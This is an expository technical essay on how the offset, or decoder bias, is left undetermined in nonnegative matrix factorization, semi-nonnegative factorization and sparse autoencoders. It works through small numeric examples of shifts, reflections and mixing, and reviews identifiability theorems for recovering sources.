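# Offsets in nonnegative matrix factorization and the bias terms of sparse autoencoders

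## Why a nonnegative code needs a zero point

Matrix factorization methods replace a large matrix X with a product WZ of two smaller matrices. Each column of X is one data point, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image or the word counts of a document. The columns of W, the dictionary, are directions in the same space as the data. Each column of Z is a code, which lists how much of each direction goes into rebuilding one data point, and a single coordinate of the code is a latent. Principal components analysis (PCA), the oldest and most familiar of these methods, puts no restriction on signs, while nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in X, W or Z.

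Here are four images of three pixels each, with an exact nonnegative factorization:

```
      X         =     W     ×       Z
 2  0  1  2         1  0       2  0  1  2
 2  3  2  3         1  1       0  3  1  1
 0  3  1  1         0  1
```

The first column of W is a part that lights the top and middle pixels, and the second lights the middle and bottom ones. The third image has the code (1, 1), one unit of each part, which gives the brightnesses 1, 2, 1. If negative values are allowed, the directions (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) also rebuild the same four images exactly. But the second image, (0, 3, 3), then has the code (1.5, −1.5), and its top pixel is dark because contributions of 1.5 and −1.5 cancel. Such a code is hard to read as a list of what the image contains. In a nonnegative code, the parts can only add brightness, so a pixel is dark only when every active part leaves it dark.

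On real data the parts are often recognizable. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies NMF with 49 latents to 13,232 photographs of faces and gets dictionary columns that look like pieces of faces. On word counts the columns tend to be topics, and a document is a weighted sum of a few of them.

Many datasets have negative entries, which no product of two nonnegative matrices can match. For such data, Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, used semi-nonnegative factorization, which keeps the code nonnegative but lets dictionary entries have either sign. They came to it from k-means clustering, which assigns each point to one cluster center. That is already a factorization, with the centers in W and a single 1 in each code. Allowing any nonnegative numbers in the codes can only improve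 the fit. On a 5×7 mixed-sign matrix, their factorization with two directions left a residual of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition, which gives the best possible fit with two directions.

Restricting the code to nonnegative values barely worsened the fit there, so the restriction may not rule out many solutions. Donoho and Stodden describe the problem geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* The points that a nonnegative code can reach form a cone, with its tip at zero and its edges along the dictionary directions. If one cone contains the data, a wider one does too, and its edges make an equally good dictionary. Requiring a nonnegative code therefore isn't enough on its own to narrow the possible dictionaries to a finite number.

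### Three points on a line

The width of the cone and the position of its tip can both vary, but only the position matters here. Suppose we model three data points on a line, 2, 3 and 5, with a single latent z ≥ 0 and the rule x = wz + b. The direction w is +1 or −1, and the offset b is the value of x when z = 0.

| Zero point b | Direction w | Code of 2 | Code of 3 | Code of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
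| 0 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Every row reconstructs the three points exactly. With the zero point at 0, the latent is active on all three, and two and a half times as active on the point at 5 as on the point at 2. With the zero point at 2, the latent is off on the lowest point. With the zero point at 5, the direction w has to reverse, because a nonnegative code can only move away from the zero point along w and the other points lie below it. The latent is then most active on the point at 2, where it was least active before.

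Suppose we read this latent as a concept, with zero meaning "absent" and larger numbers meaning "more of it". Then a different set of data points has the concept in each of the three rows, and the last row also reverses which points have more of it. The data points alone give no reason to prefer one row.

When the zero point lies inside the range of the data, one nonnegative latent is not enough. With b = 3, the points at 2 and 5 lie on opposite sides of the offset, so reaching both takes two latents with opposite directions. The codes are then (0, 1) for the point at 2, (0, 0) for the point at 3 and (2, 0) for the point at 5. The offset therefore affects how many latents a description needs, as well as what their values mean. The second row of the table comes from the first by a shift, which moves a constant from the latent into the offset. The third row comes from the second by a reflection,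 which replaces the latent with its maximum minus itself.

### Data that come with a zero

Early users of NMF seldom had to think about the zero point, because the physical meaning of their measurements determined it. A black pixel has brightness zero, and a word that does not occur in a document has a count of zero. For such data, b = 0 is so natural that people usually don't write it down.

In classical NMF, the sign restriction on the dictionary also helps, because it stops the cone from widening past the region where all entries are nonnegative. In the three-pixel example, any exact factorization with two latents must draw its directions from the plane containing the four images, and the only nonnegative vectors in that plane are sums of the two parts. The cone can't be narrower either, because the first two images are multiples of the parts, so the parts are the only answer.

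If we add 1 to every pixel, as a faint background glow would, an exact fit needs three directions instead of two, and many sets of three work, including the true parts plus the glow. Donoho and Stodden explain that the factorization is not unique whenever every entry of the data is strictly positive, because the data then lie well inside the nonnegative region and we can narrow the cone slightly without excluding any of them.

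Donoho and Stodden tested NMF on 256 stick figures, each 32 by 32 pixels, with a fixed torso of 12 pixels and four limbs that each take one of four positions. NMF found all 16 combinations of limb and position, but several also contained traces of the torso. Donoho and Stodden correctly treated this as a small violation of their assumptions. It is also what one would expect from a missing offset. The torso is the same in every image, so it belongs in the offset b, and without b the latents have to represent it. Each figure shows each limb in exactly one position, so adding the torso to the latents for all four positions of one limb reconstructs every image perfectly.

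The standard way to handle a constant background in PCA is to subtract the mean before fitting. Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Low Rank Models*, point out that this makes no sense for NMF because it creates negative entries. They suggest fitting an offset inside the model instead. One way is to add an extra latent, hold it at 1 for every data point and leave its dictionary column unpenalized, so that the column becomes the offset. A 2007 paper had already studied affine NMF, in which the algorithm fits a nonnegative offset vector along with the two factors.

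### Activations and sparse autoencoders

The question is harder to avoid with data from inside a neural network. A network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Work in this field often looks for directions in activation vectors that correspond to recognizable concepts. These vectors commonly have both positive and negative entries, so *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-nonnegative factorization instead of NMF. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) makes the same choice for activations in the feed-forward layers of language models.

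A dictionary with free signs handles negative entries but does not supply a zero point. Some activations have one, such as the output of a neuron that is either off or positive, but a general signed vector has no counterpart of the black pixel. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work out what happens when the whole space is shifted. If each activation is written as an offset b plus a weighted sum of directions, adding one fixed vector to every activation and to b leaves all the weights unchanged. The weights therefore depend on where the data lie relative to b, not relative to the origin of the coordinates.

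This result applies only when the data and the offset move together. In the three-point example, only the offset moved, and the codes changed. Yao and colleagues distinguish the two cases and note that the latent coordinates have a separate ambiguity, which sparsity reduces but does not generally remove.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is now a common tool for splitting activations into nonnegative codes. The thought behind it is that a network may represent many more concepts than its activation vector has entries, with only a few of them present at any one time. An SAE therefore has far more latents than the activation has entries, and keeps most of them at zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. An encoder computes the code from the activation x,

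z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number by zero and so makes the code nonnegative. A linear decoder then rebuilds the activation as Wz + b. Training minimizes

‖x − (Wz + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on average over the data. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values times a strength λ, and for a nonnegative code that is simply λ times the total activity.

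If the dictionary columns could have any length, halving every latent and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and repeating this would drive the penalty toward zero. To prevent this, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) follows common practice and fixes each column at length one.

Other designs get sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU, which He and colleagues use for their own models, sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and training penalizes the number of active latents. Their SAEs for the smallest of three Qwen3 models have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

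The decoder of a sparse autoencoder is the affine model x ≈ Wz + b, in which the decoder bias b serves as the offset. Dorrell studies the problem without the encoder, letting each data point take whichever nonnegative code fits best. This reduces the problem to semi-nonnegative matrix factorization with an offset and a sparsity penalty. Dorrell calls nonnegativity common but not essential, and gives much the same reason for it as users of NMF had, that a component should contribute in one direction only.

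The encoder also has a bias, which sets how strong the encoder's input must be before a latent switches on. For the three points 2, 3 and 5, an encoder with weight 1 and bias −2 produces the codes 0, 1 and 3, which a decoder with b = 2 and w = +1 maps back to the data exactly. An encoder with weight −1 and bias 5 produces 3, 2 and 0, and a decoder with b = 5 and w = −1 also reconstructs the data exactly. Adding an encoder therefore does not determine which data value has a code of zero. The L1 penalty does differ between the two autoencoders, since the codes add up to 4 when b = 2 and 5 when b = 5 (and to 10 when b = 0).

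### What counts as determined

A factorization is *identifiable* if the data and the fitting rule determine it. Without constraints, no factorization is identifiable, because for any invertible matrix Q, the dictionary WQ with the codes Q⁻¹Z gives the same product as W with Z. The signed directions for the three-pixel images arose this way. Nonnegativity and sparsity rule out most choices of Q.

Two changes always leave the product of the factors the same: reordering the latents along with their dictionary columns, and multiplying a latent by a positive number while dividing its column by the same number. Fu and colleagues therefore call a factorization identifiable, under some stated condition on the true factors, if every solution equals the true one up to a reordering and rescaling of the columns. Fixing the columns at length one rules out rescaling but still allows reordering. Neither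 change matters much, since the latents still represent the same things. A shift or a reflection matters more because it changes which data points count as zero, or which direction a latent runs. A useful definition for the affine model must therefore also require the fit to recover b.

Fu and colleagues also treat identifiability as depending on both the data and the fitting criterion. The same data, generated by the same true factors, may determine those factors under one criterion but not under another. This raises two questions about the offset b. Do the data determine b if we require only nonnegative codes and a good fit? If not, is b determined by the sparsity penalty, the form of the encoder, its initial value in training, or a researcher's choice to subtract the mean beforehand?

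## What an exact fit leaves undetermined

If we ask only for nonnegative codes and a good fit, the data do not determine the offset. Several changes to W, Z and b together leave every reconstruction Wz + b exactly as it was, so the reconstruction error is the same before and after, whether the fit is perfect or poor. One small example can show all of them. Take four points in the plane,

A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1), C = (1, 3), D = (2, 2),

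and two latents, z₁ with direction w₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ with direction w₂ = (0, 1). With the offset at b = (1, 1), the codes are (0, 0) for A, (3, 0) for B, (0, 2) for C and (1, 1) for D.

### Shifts

Adding a constant t_j to latent j on every data point moves every reconstruction by t_j w_j. Subtracting t_j w_j from the offset moves them all back. For all latents at once,

WZ + b1ᵀ = W(Z + t1ᵀ) + (b − Wt)1ᵀ.

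The only condition is that Z + t1ᵀ has no negative entries. Both latents in the example have a minimum of zero, so t can be any nonnegative vector. With t = (1, 1), the offset moves to the origin and the codes become (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), which equal the data. With t = (10, 0), the offset moves to (−9, 1) and z₁ ranges from 10 to 13 instead of 0 to 3.

Laurberg and Hansen (2007) point out this identity for affine NMF in *On Affine Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*. The offset there must also be nonnegative, so t can't go beyond (1, 1) in the example. Within that limit, a latent that never reaches zero has the same effect as an offset.

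The usual remedy is to require every latent to be zero on at least one data point. For given directions, that leaves exactly one t and so one offset. But the rule is fragile because it depends on the most extreme point. If we add a stray measurement at (0.5, 1), the offset moves to (0.5, 1) and z₁ rises by 0.5 on all the other points. Laurberg and Hansen raise a similar concern about the common shortcut of subtracting each pixel's smallest value before running NMF. They write that it is not clear that this recovers the true factors when the data contain noise.

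### Reflections

Requiring each latent to reach zero does not settle which end of its range is the zero end. Let m_j be the largest value of z_j in the data. Then

w_j z_j + b = (−w_j)(m_j − z_j) + (b + m_j w_j).

The new latent m_j − z_j is nonnegative, has the same range as the old one, and is zero wherever the old one was at its maximum. In the example m₁ = 3 and m₂ = 2, and we can reflect either latent, both or neither:

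| Reflected | Offset | Directions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| z₁ | (4, 1) | (−1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| z₂ | (1, 3) | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| both | (4, 3) | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |

All four rows reconstruct the data exactly, with unit-length directions and each latent equal to zero on at least one data point. In the last row, the offset does not coincide with any data point, so no point has an all-zero code.

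We can reflect each latent separately, so k latents allow up to 2^k equally exact fits. A dead latent adds none, because its maximum is zero. Every latent has a maximum on a finite dataset, so reflection is always possible. But if a latent's distribution has no upper limit, m_j keeps growing as we collect more data, and the reflected offset moves further out.

A reflection turns a latent that marks the presence of a feature into one that marks its absence. Suppose a latent is 1 on French text and 0 on everything else. Its reflection is 0 on French text and 1 on everything else, and the offset shifts to make French the baseline. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well.

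For variables that are always 0 or 1, this operation is a flip. *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2013) is about networks of such variables, including restricted Boltzmann machines, which have one visible and one hidden layer. It contains a proof that the training gradient of a centered machine is invariant to flipping a variable, provided the variable's offset parameter flips too. This condition matches the second half of the identity above, where b becomes b + m_j w_j.

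A nonnegative dictionary rules out reflections, because −w_j would have negative entries. Affine NMF therefore excludes them, but semi-nonnegative factorization and sparse autoencoders allow them because their dictionaries are signed. These methods need another criterion to select between the original and reflected versions. A sparsity penalty is usually enough, because reflecting a rarely active latent makes it almost always active.

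The form of the encoder can also prevent an exact reflection. Suppose a latent's input to the ReLU is −1, 0 and 2 on three data points. The latent is then 0, 0 and 2, and its reflection should be 2, 2 and 0. Reversing the encoder weights and setting the bias to match gives 3, 2 and 0, which is wrong for the first point, where the ReLU had set a negative input to zero. A standard SAE can therefore produce an exact reflection only if the latent's input is never negative, or if some other encoder direction happens to give the right values. Dorrell's version of the problem doesn't have this obstacle, because each data point takes whichever nonnegative code suits it best.

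### Mixing, and the offset as a latent that is always on

Shifts and reflections treat the latents one at a time. To see what happens when we combine latents, it helps to write out the extra latent, fixed at 1, with which Udell and colleagues represent the offset:

WZ + b1ᵀ = [W b] × [Z; 1ᵀ].

Adding a row of ones below Z turns the affine model with k latents into an ordinary factorization with k + 1 latents, where the extra latent is fixed at 1 and carries no penalty. An SAE without a decoder bias could reproduce the offset (1, 1) with a latent of constant value √2 in that direction, but an L1 penalty would then add √2 λ to the loss for every data point.

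In an ordinary factorization we can insert any invertible matrix between the two factors. To keep the extra latent at 1, the inserted matrix must have the bottom row (0, …, 0, 1). Calling its upper left block Q and the rest of its last column t, and multiplying out, we get

Z′ = QZ + t1ᵀ, W′ = WQ⁻¹, b′ = b − WQ⁻¹t.

Substituting these into W′Z′ + b′1ᵀ gives back WZ + b1ᵀ. A shift is the case where Q is the identity matrix. To reflect latent j, we change the j-th diagonal entry of the identity to −1 and set t_j = m_j. All other choices of Q mix latents, except those that only reorder or rescale them.

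For example, let the new latents be z₁ + z₂ and z₂ − z₁ + 3. The codes of A, B, C and D become (0, 3), (3, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 3). The directions become (½, ½) and (−½, ½), and the offset is (2.5, −0.5). The fit still reproduces every point exactly. For D, it gives (2.5, −0.5) + 2(½, ½) + 3(−½, ½) = (2, 2). Both new latents reach zero, so the fit satisfies the rule that removed shifts.

The constant 3 kept z₂ − z₁ from going negative, and we can do the same for any Q. Adding a large enough t to QZ removes any negative values, and the offset absorbs the change. So if the dictionary is signed and the model has an offset, requiring nonnegative codes doesn't rule out any mixing. It doesn't reduce accuracy either. We can take the best PCA fit with k components and an offset, then add constants until all the scores are nonnegative, which gives a nonnegative code with the same error.

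Gillis and Kumar (2014) prove in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that, without an offset, one can make the code of any factorization with k components nonnegative by adding at most one latent. The new latent's direction is minus the sum of all the others. The k + 1 directions then add up to zero, so raising all the latents by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction, and one can raise them on each data point by as much as it takes to make them nonnegative. The paper also proves that the extra latent is unnecessary when all the nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin.

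To find which offsets are possible, we can subtract a candidate offset b from the data and apply this second result. In the example, two latents are enough for an exact fit if b is outside the triangle ABC or at one of its corners, because all the data then lie to one side of b. If b is anywhere else in the triangle, some of the data lie in opposing directions from it, and an exact fit needs a third latent. With b at D, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) work, with codes (0, 0, 1) for A, (3, 0, 1) for B, (0, 2, 1) for C and zero for D. With three latents, then, the offset can be anywhere in the plane. A sparse autoencoder has many more latents than its activations have dimensions, so if its codes are free, the quality of the fit does not restrict b.

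Requiring the dictionary to be nonnegative allows fewer exact fits. In *Non-Negative Source Separation*, Moussaoui, Brie and Idier (2005) derive the range of solutions that remain for two sources and no offset. They simulated ten mixtures of two spectra, each with 500 samples, similar to measurements in analytical chemistry. Nonnegativity alone allowed the recovered first spectrum to contain up to 19 percent of the second, and vice versa. The solution is unique only if both factors have zeros in the right places.

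Sometimes the alternatives are far from the true answer. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three latents and six data points. The codes are the six orderings of 1, α and 0, and the dictionary is the transpose of the code matrix. With α = 0.5, we can replace each latent by two thirds of the sum of the other two, minus one third of itself, and both factors stay nonnegative. The code (0.5, 1, 0), for example, becomes (0.5, 0, 1). With α = 0.3, the same replacement produces a negative entry, and the factorization is unique.

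An ordinary factorization is identifiable when the only allowed Q are those that reorder or rescale the latents. Laurberg and colleagues show that every alternative has the form WQ⁻¹, QZ as long as there are no more latents than the rank of the data. With more latents, there can be alternatives that are not related by any Q. Their example is a set of four images of four pixels, each with two pixels lit, whose matrix has rank 3. With four latents, the dictionary can consist of the four images, each used once, or of the four single pixels. No invertible matrix turns one dictionary into the other. SAEs normally have more latents than the rank of the data, so the mixing identity gives only some of their equally good fits.

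For the affine model, identifying the offset also requires t to be zero, which not every definition of recovery includes. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) counts a source as recovered if a latent equals it up to scale and an arbitrary constant, and it reverses the sign of sources "without loss of generality". That makes sense for asking whether latents mix sources, but recovery in this sense does not by itself determine a source's zero point.

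### Codes with a constant sum

There is one more way to change the offset, and it leaves the codes alone. If every code sums to 1, then

WZ + b1ᵀ = (W + b1ᵀ)Z,

where the 1ᵀ on the right has one entry per latent. Adding b to every dictionary column has the same effect as adding it once to every reconstruction, because the weights on the columns total 1. The offset has disappeared into the dictionary. We can also move any other vector v in this way, by adding v to every column and subtracting it from b.

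The four points are again fitted exactly if the dictionary columns are A, B and C and there is no offset. D then has the code (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), and the other three points each have a code with a single 1 and two 0s. Because every code sums to 1, we can subtract any vector from all three columns and add it back as the offset without changing the fit. For example, subtracting (2, 1) gives the columns (−1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 2). No code is all zeros, so the offset no longer marks the point where every latent is off.

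Some choices of offset let us drop a latent. If we subtract A from every column, the first column becomes zero and we no longer need its latent. The result is the original fit with offset (1, 1), except for the lengths of the directions. Subtracting B gives a different fit with two latents. Its offset is (4, 1), its directions are (−3, 0) and (−3, 2), and D has the code (1/6, 1/2). The table of reflections also has a row with offset (4, 1), but its directions and codes are different. So knowing the correct offset would not be enough to determine the code.

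Constant sums are common in practice. If we convert word counts to proportions, so that each document sums to 1, and scale the dictionary columns to sum to 1 as well, the codes in an exact NMF must also sum to 1. With a nonnegative offset b whose entries sum to 0.2, the codes would all sum to 0.8, and we could fold the offset into the dictionary by adding b/0.8 to each column. The offset is therefore never necessary in an exact affine NMF of proportions. Laurberg and Hansen normalized the codes to sum to 1 in one of their simulations, so a good fit alone could not have shown which part of the data belonged to the offset and which to the dictionary in that simulation.

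Only some of the latents need to have a constant sum. In Donoho and Stodden's stick figures, the four latents for the positions of one limb always sum to 1, so those four columns can absorb the torso.

Researchers who require codes to sum to 1 use this freedom. *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* (2014) adopts the requirement so that the origin is not treated differently from other possible dictionary columns. *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) subtracts a point, such as the sample mean, from the data and every dictionary column, and keeps the same codes. It also notes that such factorizations are never unique without further constraints. The columns are the corners of a shape that encloses the data, and one can always choose a larger shape.

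In these models, centering affects only the computation. In *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron center the data to speed up their algorithm. Centering leaves the best codes unchanged but makes the error change more evenly as the codes vary, so the algorithm can take longer steps. For the two-column dictionary in their illustration, the constant that limits the step size falls from about 0.76 to 0.14, which allows steps about five times as long.

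### Why principal components can use the mean

PCA with an offset has the same shift identity, except that t can be anything because the codes (usually called scores) may be negative. The offset is not usually a concern in PCA, however, because the scores must average zero (Song, 2019, *Fusing heterogeneous data sets*). The model is unidentifiable without this condition, which makes the fitted offset equal the mean of the data.

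This follows from a relation that holds for signed and nonnegative codes alike. Write x̄ for the mean of the data and z̄ for the mean code. For any given W and Z, the offset with the smallest squared error is

b = x̄ − Wz̄.

If z̄ = 0, then b = x̄, but a nonnegative code can average zero only if every latent is always zero. The data mean determines only the sum b + Wz̄, which is (2, 1.75) for every fit in the example. The original fit divides this sum into an offset of (1, 1) and an average contribution of (1, 0.75) from the latents, and the fit with both latents reflected divides it into (4, 3) and (−2, −1.25).

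We could still set b = x̄ without fixing the mean code z̄. Then Wz̄ must be zero, so the latents' contributions have to cancel on average. This requires directions that oppose one another and at least one more latent than the data have dimensions, which agrees with Gillis and Kumar's condition.

The PCA rule also relies on squared error. For tables of zeros and ones, Song describes logistic PCA, which models the log-odds of a one instead of the value itself. With no components, the offset is the log-odds of the proportion of ones in each column. Once the model has components, the offset is no longer unique, and Song suggests fixing it at those log-odds when comparing models of different sizes.

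PCA has the mixing problem too, and users normally resolve it by choosing orthogonal directions, which is a convention. But mixing never moves the PCA offset. If the scores average zero, any weighted sums of them also average zero, so t stays at zero and b stays at the mean. Mixing can, however, change a minimum. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both have a minimum of 0, but z₂ − z₁ has a minimum of −3, and the shift that raised it to 0 moved the offset from (1, 1) to (2.5, −0.5). With nonnegative codes, we therefore can't determine the offset before the directions.

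## When nonnegativity and low activity recover the sources

If we know the offset, we can often determine the dictionary directions. Several uniqueness theorems assume that a true dictionary and true codes generated the data, with no offset or a known one, and give conditions under which no other dictionary fits. This literature calls the true latents *sources*.

### Theorems that assume a known zero

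Donoho and Stodden proved that nonnegative matrix factorization recovers the sources of images built from parts, where each part takes one of several positions, under two main conditions. The first, separability, requires each part in each position to have one pixel that is bright only when that part is in that position. The second requires the dataset to contain every combination of positions. Each latent is then exactly zero on enough images to determine one face of the cone that contains the data, and the faces together determine the cone. An unknown background brightness breaks this argument because the identifying pixels are then never dark.

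Laurberg and colleagues prove that in any unique NMF of a finite dataset, for every pair of latents, some data point has the first at zero and the second active. If we place the zero point too low, every code gains a positive constant and no such data point remains.

These results restrict the dictionary to nonnegative entries. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, allow it any signs, as long as its columns are linearly independent, and put the whole burden on the codes. The strict version of their condition, also called separability, is that each latent has a data point on which it alone is active. The weaker version is that the codes are *sufficiently scattered*. For k latents, the cone spanned by the codes must contain the circular cone

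z₁ + … + z_k ≥ √(k − 1) ‖z‖,

which just touches every face of the nonnegative region. A second, technical requirement limits where the boundaries may meet. With two latents, the circular cone is the whole quadrant, so the two versions coincide. With three or more, the codes have to spread around the boundary, but no data point needs to have a single active latent. Under this condition, the true dictionary is the one with the smallest det(WᵀW), the squared volume spanned by its columns, among all exact fits in which each latent sums to 1 over the dataset.

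The four points A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1), C = (1, 3) and D = (2, 2) show what happens when the zero point is wrong. Measured from (1, 1), B and C lie on the two axes, so the codes are separable and the method returns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Measured from the origin, A and D are nonnegative combinations of B and C (for example, D is 4/11 of B plus 6/11 of C), so the codes are again separable, but the method returns the directions (4, 1) and (1, 3). The theorem holds in both cases, so a unique answer is not evidence that the zero point was right.

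Plumbley's work on independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent sources behind a linear mixture, has the same dependence. *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Plumbley, 2002) covers nonnegative sources. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) describes Plumbley's method in two steps. The first is to whiten the data with a linear map that makes their covariance the identity matrix. If the sources have unit variance, the whitened data are a rotation of the sources, possibly with a reflection. The second step is to look for a rotation that makes every output nonnegative.

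Plumbley proved that if the sources are independent and *well grounded*, only the sources themselves, in some order, pass this test. A source is well grounded if it has a positive probability of falling below any positive number, however small. Oja and Plumbley (2004), in *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, added a gradient method guaranteed to find the rotation.

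Whitening usually includes subtracting the mean, but here it must not, because, as Pehlevan and colleagues point out, the nonnegativity of the sources could then no longer be used. Suppose two independent sources are each uniform between 0 and 3.46, which gives them unit variance. The data fill a square with one corner at the origin, and even a slight rotation about the origin makes some coordinates negative. If an unknown offset adds 1 to both coordinates, the square can rotate by up to 12.6 degrees either way without any coordinate becoming negative. If the offset subtracts 1, the origin lies inside the square, and every rotation leaves some coordinates negative. Subtracting the mean has the same effect.

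### Charging for activity

We don't need to know the zero point if we give each latent its own constant, just large enough to keep it nonnegative, and look for the directions that need the smallest constants. For a square centered on zero with sides of length 2, a latent aligned with a side needs a constant of 1. A latent turned by an angle θ needs |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which reaches 1.41 at 45 degrees. The smallest constants therefore identify the directions of the square's sides, wherever its center was originally.

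*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. Suppose the sources are independent, with equal variances and the same symmetric range, and each latent is a weighted sum of sources plus a constant. If the latents must be nonnegative and their total variance is fixed, then no latent depends on more than one source when the mean of ‖z‖² is at its minimum.

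The mean of z² is the variance of z plus its squared mean, and the total variance is fixed, so only the means matter in the proof. When the sources are independent, the smallest value of a weighted sum is the sum of the smallest values of its terms. The constant that keeps a mixed latent nonnegative must therefore offset the smallest values of all its terms together. For two sources that are uniform between −1 and 1, the latent 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ needs a constant of 1.4, which gives a mean square of 2.29. A latent with the same variance that depends only on s₁ needs a constant of 1, which gives a mean square of 1.33.

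In simulations with six independent sources, Whittington and colleagues found that linear networks assigned each latent to a single source only when nonnegativity, the activity cost and a cost on the weights were all present. They attribute the separation to nonnegativity because sparsity constraints did not produce it.

The argument requires only that the sources reach their extremes together on some data point, not that they be fully independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that the sources separate if the dataset contains every combination of their extreme values, however strongly they correlate elsewhere. If some of these combinations are missing, a mixed latent may need a smaller constant. In one of their datasets, removing a single point changed the optimal code from separate to mixed.

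Nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern, although the proof does not cover them. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Removing corner combinations of the two answers caused the hidden layer to mix the answers. Introducing correlations of comparable strength while keeping the corners caused much less mixing.

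### The nonnegative affine autoencoder

Both papers assume that the true dictionary has orthogonal columns. *Convex Efficient Coding* drops this assumption. Dorrell and colleagues generate data as x = As, where A is the true dictionary and s the sources. There are fewer sources than data dimensions, and the columns of A are linearly independent. The autoencoder has to satisfy

z = W_enc x + b_enc, x = Wz + b, z ≥ 0

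exactly on every data point. Among all autoencoders that do, the optimal one minimizes

mean of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W‖²),

where ‖·‖² for a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Here λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights, not on the code. It does the job that unit-length columns do in a sparse autoencoder. The biases b_enc and b carry no penalty of their own, so a bias costs something only if it makes the latents larger.

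Let s̄ be the sources with their means subtracted and Σ their covariance. The orientation of a source is arbitrary, so we can reverse any source whose maximum is closer to its mean than its minimum is. A latent that reads the mixture wᵀs̄ needs the constant −min(wᵀs̄), where the minimum is over the data points. Its activity cost is

mean of z² = wᵀΣw + (min wᵀs̄)².

Suppose first that each latent reads one source, with some gain d_j, so that z_j = d_j(s̄_j − min s̄_j). A larger gain raises the activity and the encoder weights but allows smaller decoder weights. Balancing the two gives 1/d_j² = D_jj, where D is the diagonal matrix with

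D_jj = √{ [Σ_jj + (min s̄_j)² + λ((AᵀA)⁻¹)_jj] / [λ(AᵀA)_jj] }.

Now add one more latent that reads a mixture w very faintly, with gain ε. To leading order, the total cost changes by

ε² [(min wᵀs̄)² − wᵀFw], with F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ.

The first term of F is the reduction in decoder weights, since the new latent takes over part of the reconstruction from the others. The second and third terms subtract the encoder weights and variance that the new latent adds. Its constant adds a further (min wᵀs̄)² to the objective. If F is larger than this amount for some w, a mixed latent lowers the objective and the separate code is not optimal.

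The diagonal entries of F always equal (min s̄_j)². The activity added and the activity saved are therefore equal when w picks out a single source, as they should be, because copying a source into a second latent changes nothing important. They can differ only when w mixes sources.

The paper states the condition geometrically. The set of points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 is an ellipse when F is positive definite, and it extends √(wᵀFw) from the center in a unit direction w. The inequality (min wᵀs̄)² ≥ wᵀFw holds for every w exactly when the convex hull of the centered sources, the smallest convex shape containing them, contains the ellipse. The sources are *tightly scattered* if the hull contains the ellipse and touches it only in the directions of the source axes. The theorem is that the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if they are tightly scattered. Recovery means that each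 latent depends on at most one source and every source has at least one latent.

The faint-latent calculation shows only that no small change improves the separate code. To rule out a better code further away, Dorrell and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of ZᵀZ, the matrix of dot products between the codes of different data points. With enough latents, the problem is convex in this matrix, so a local minimum is also a global one. They then show that one more latent than there are sources is enough. Finally, they consider whether another code could do equally well. Any such code must be a rotation of the separate one with equally large constants in total, and no rotation that mixes sources meets this condition when the hull touches the ellipse only along the axes.

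The "only if" is slightly too strong at the exact border. With two sources, the products w₁w₂ of the mixed latents in an optimal code must sum to zero, so a latent along (1, 1) can appear only alongside one whose weights have opposite signs. The answer is therefore still unique when the hull touches the ellipse at (1, 1) and nowhere else off the axes.

### A square, a disc and a diamond

The condition is easiest to check when the columns of A are orthogonal and have length one, so that AᵀA = I. Then λ cancels and F becomes

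F_jj = (min s̄_j)², F_jk = −Σ_jk for j ≠ k,

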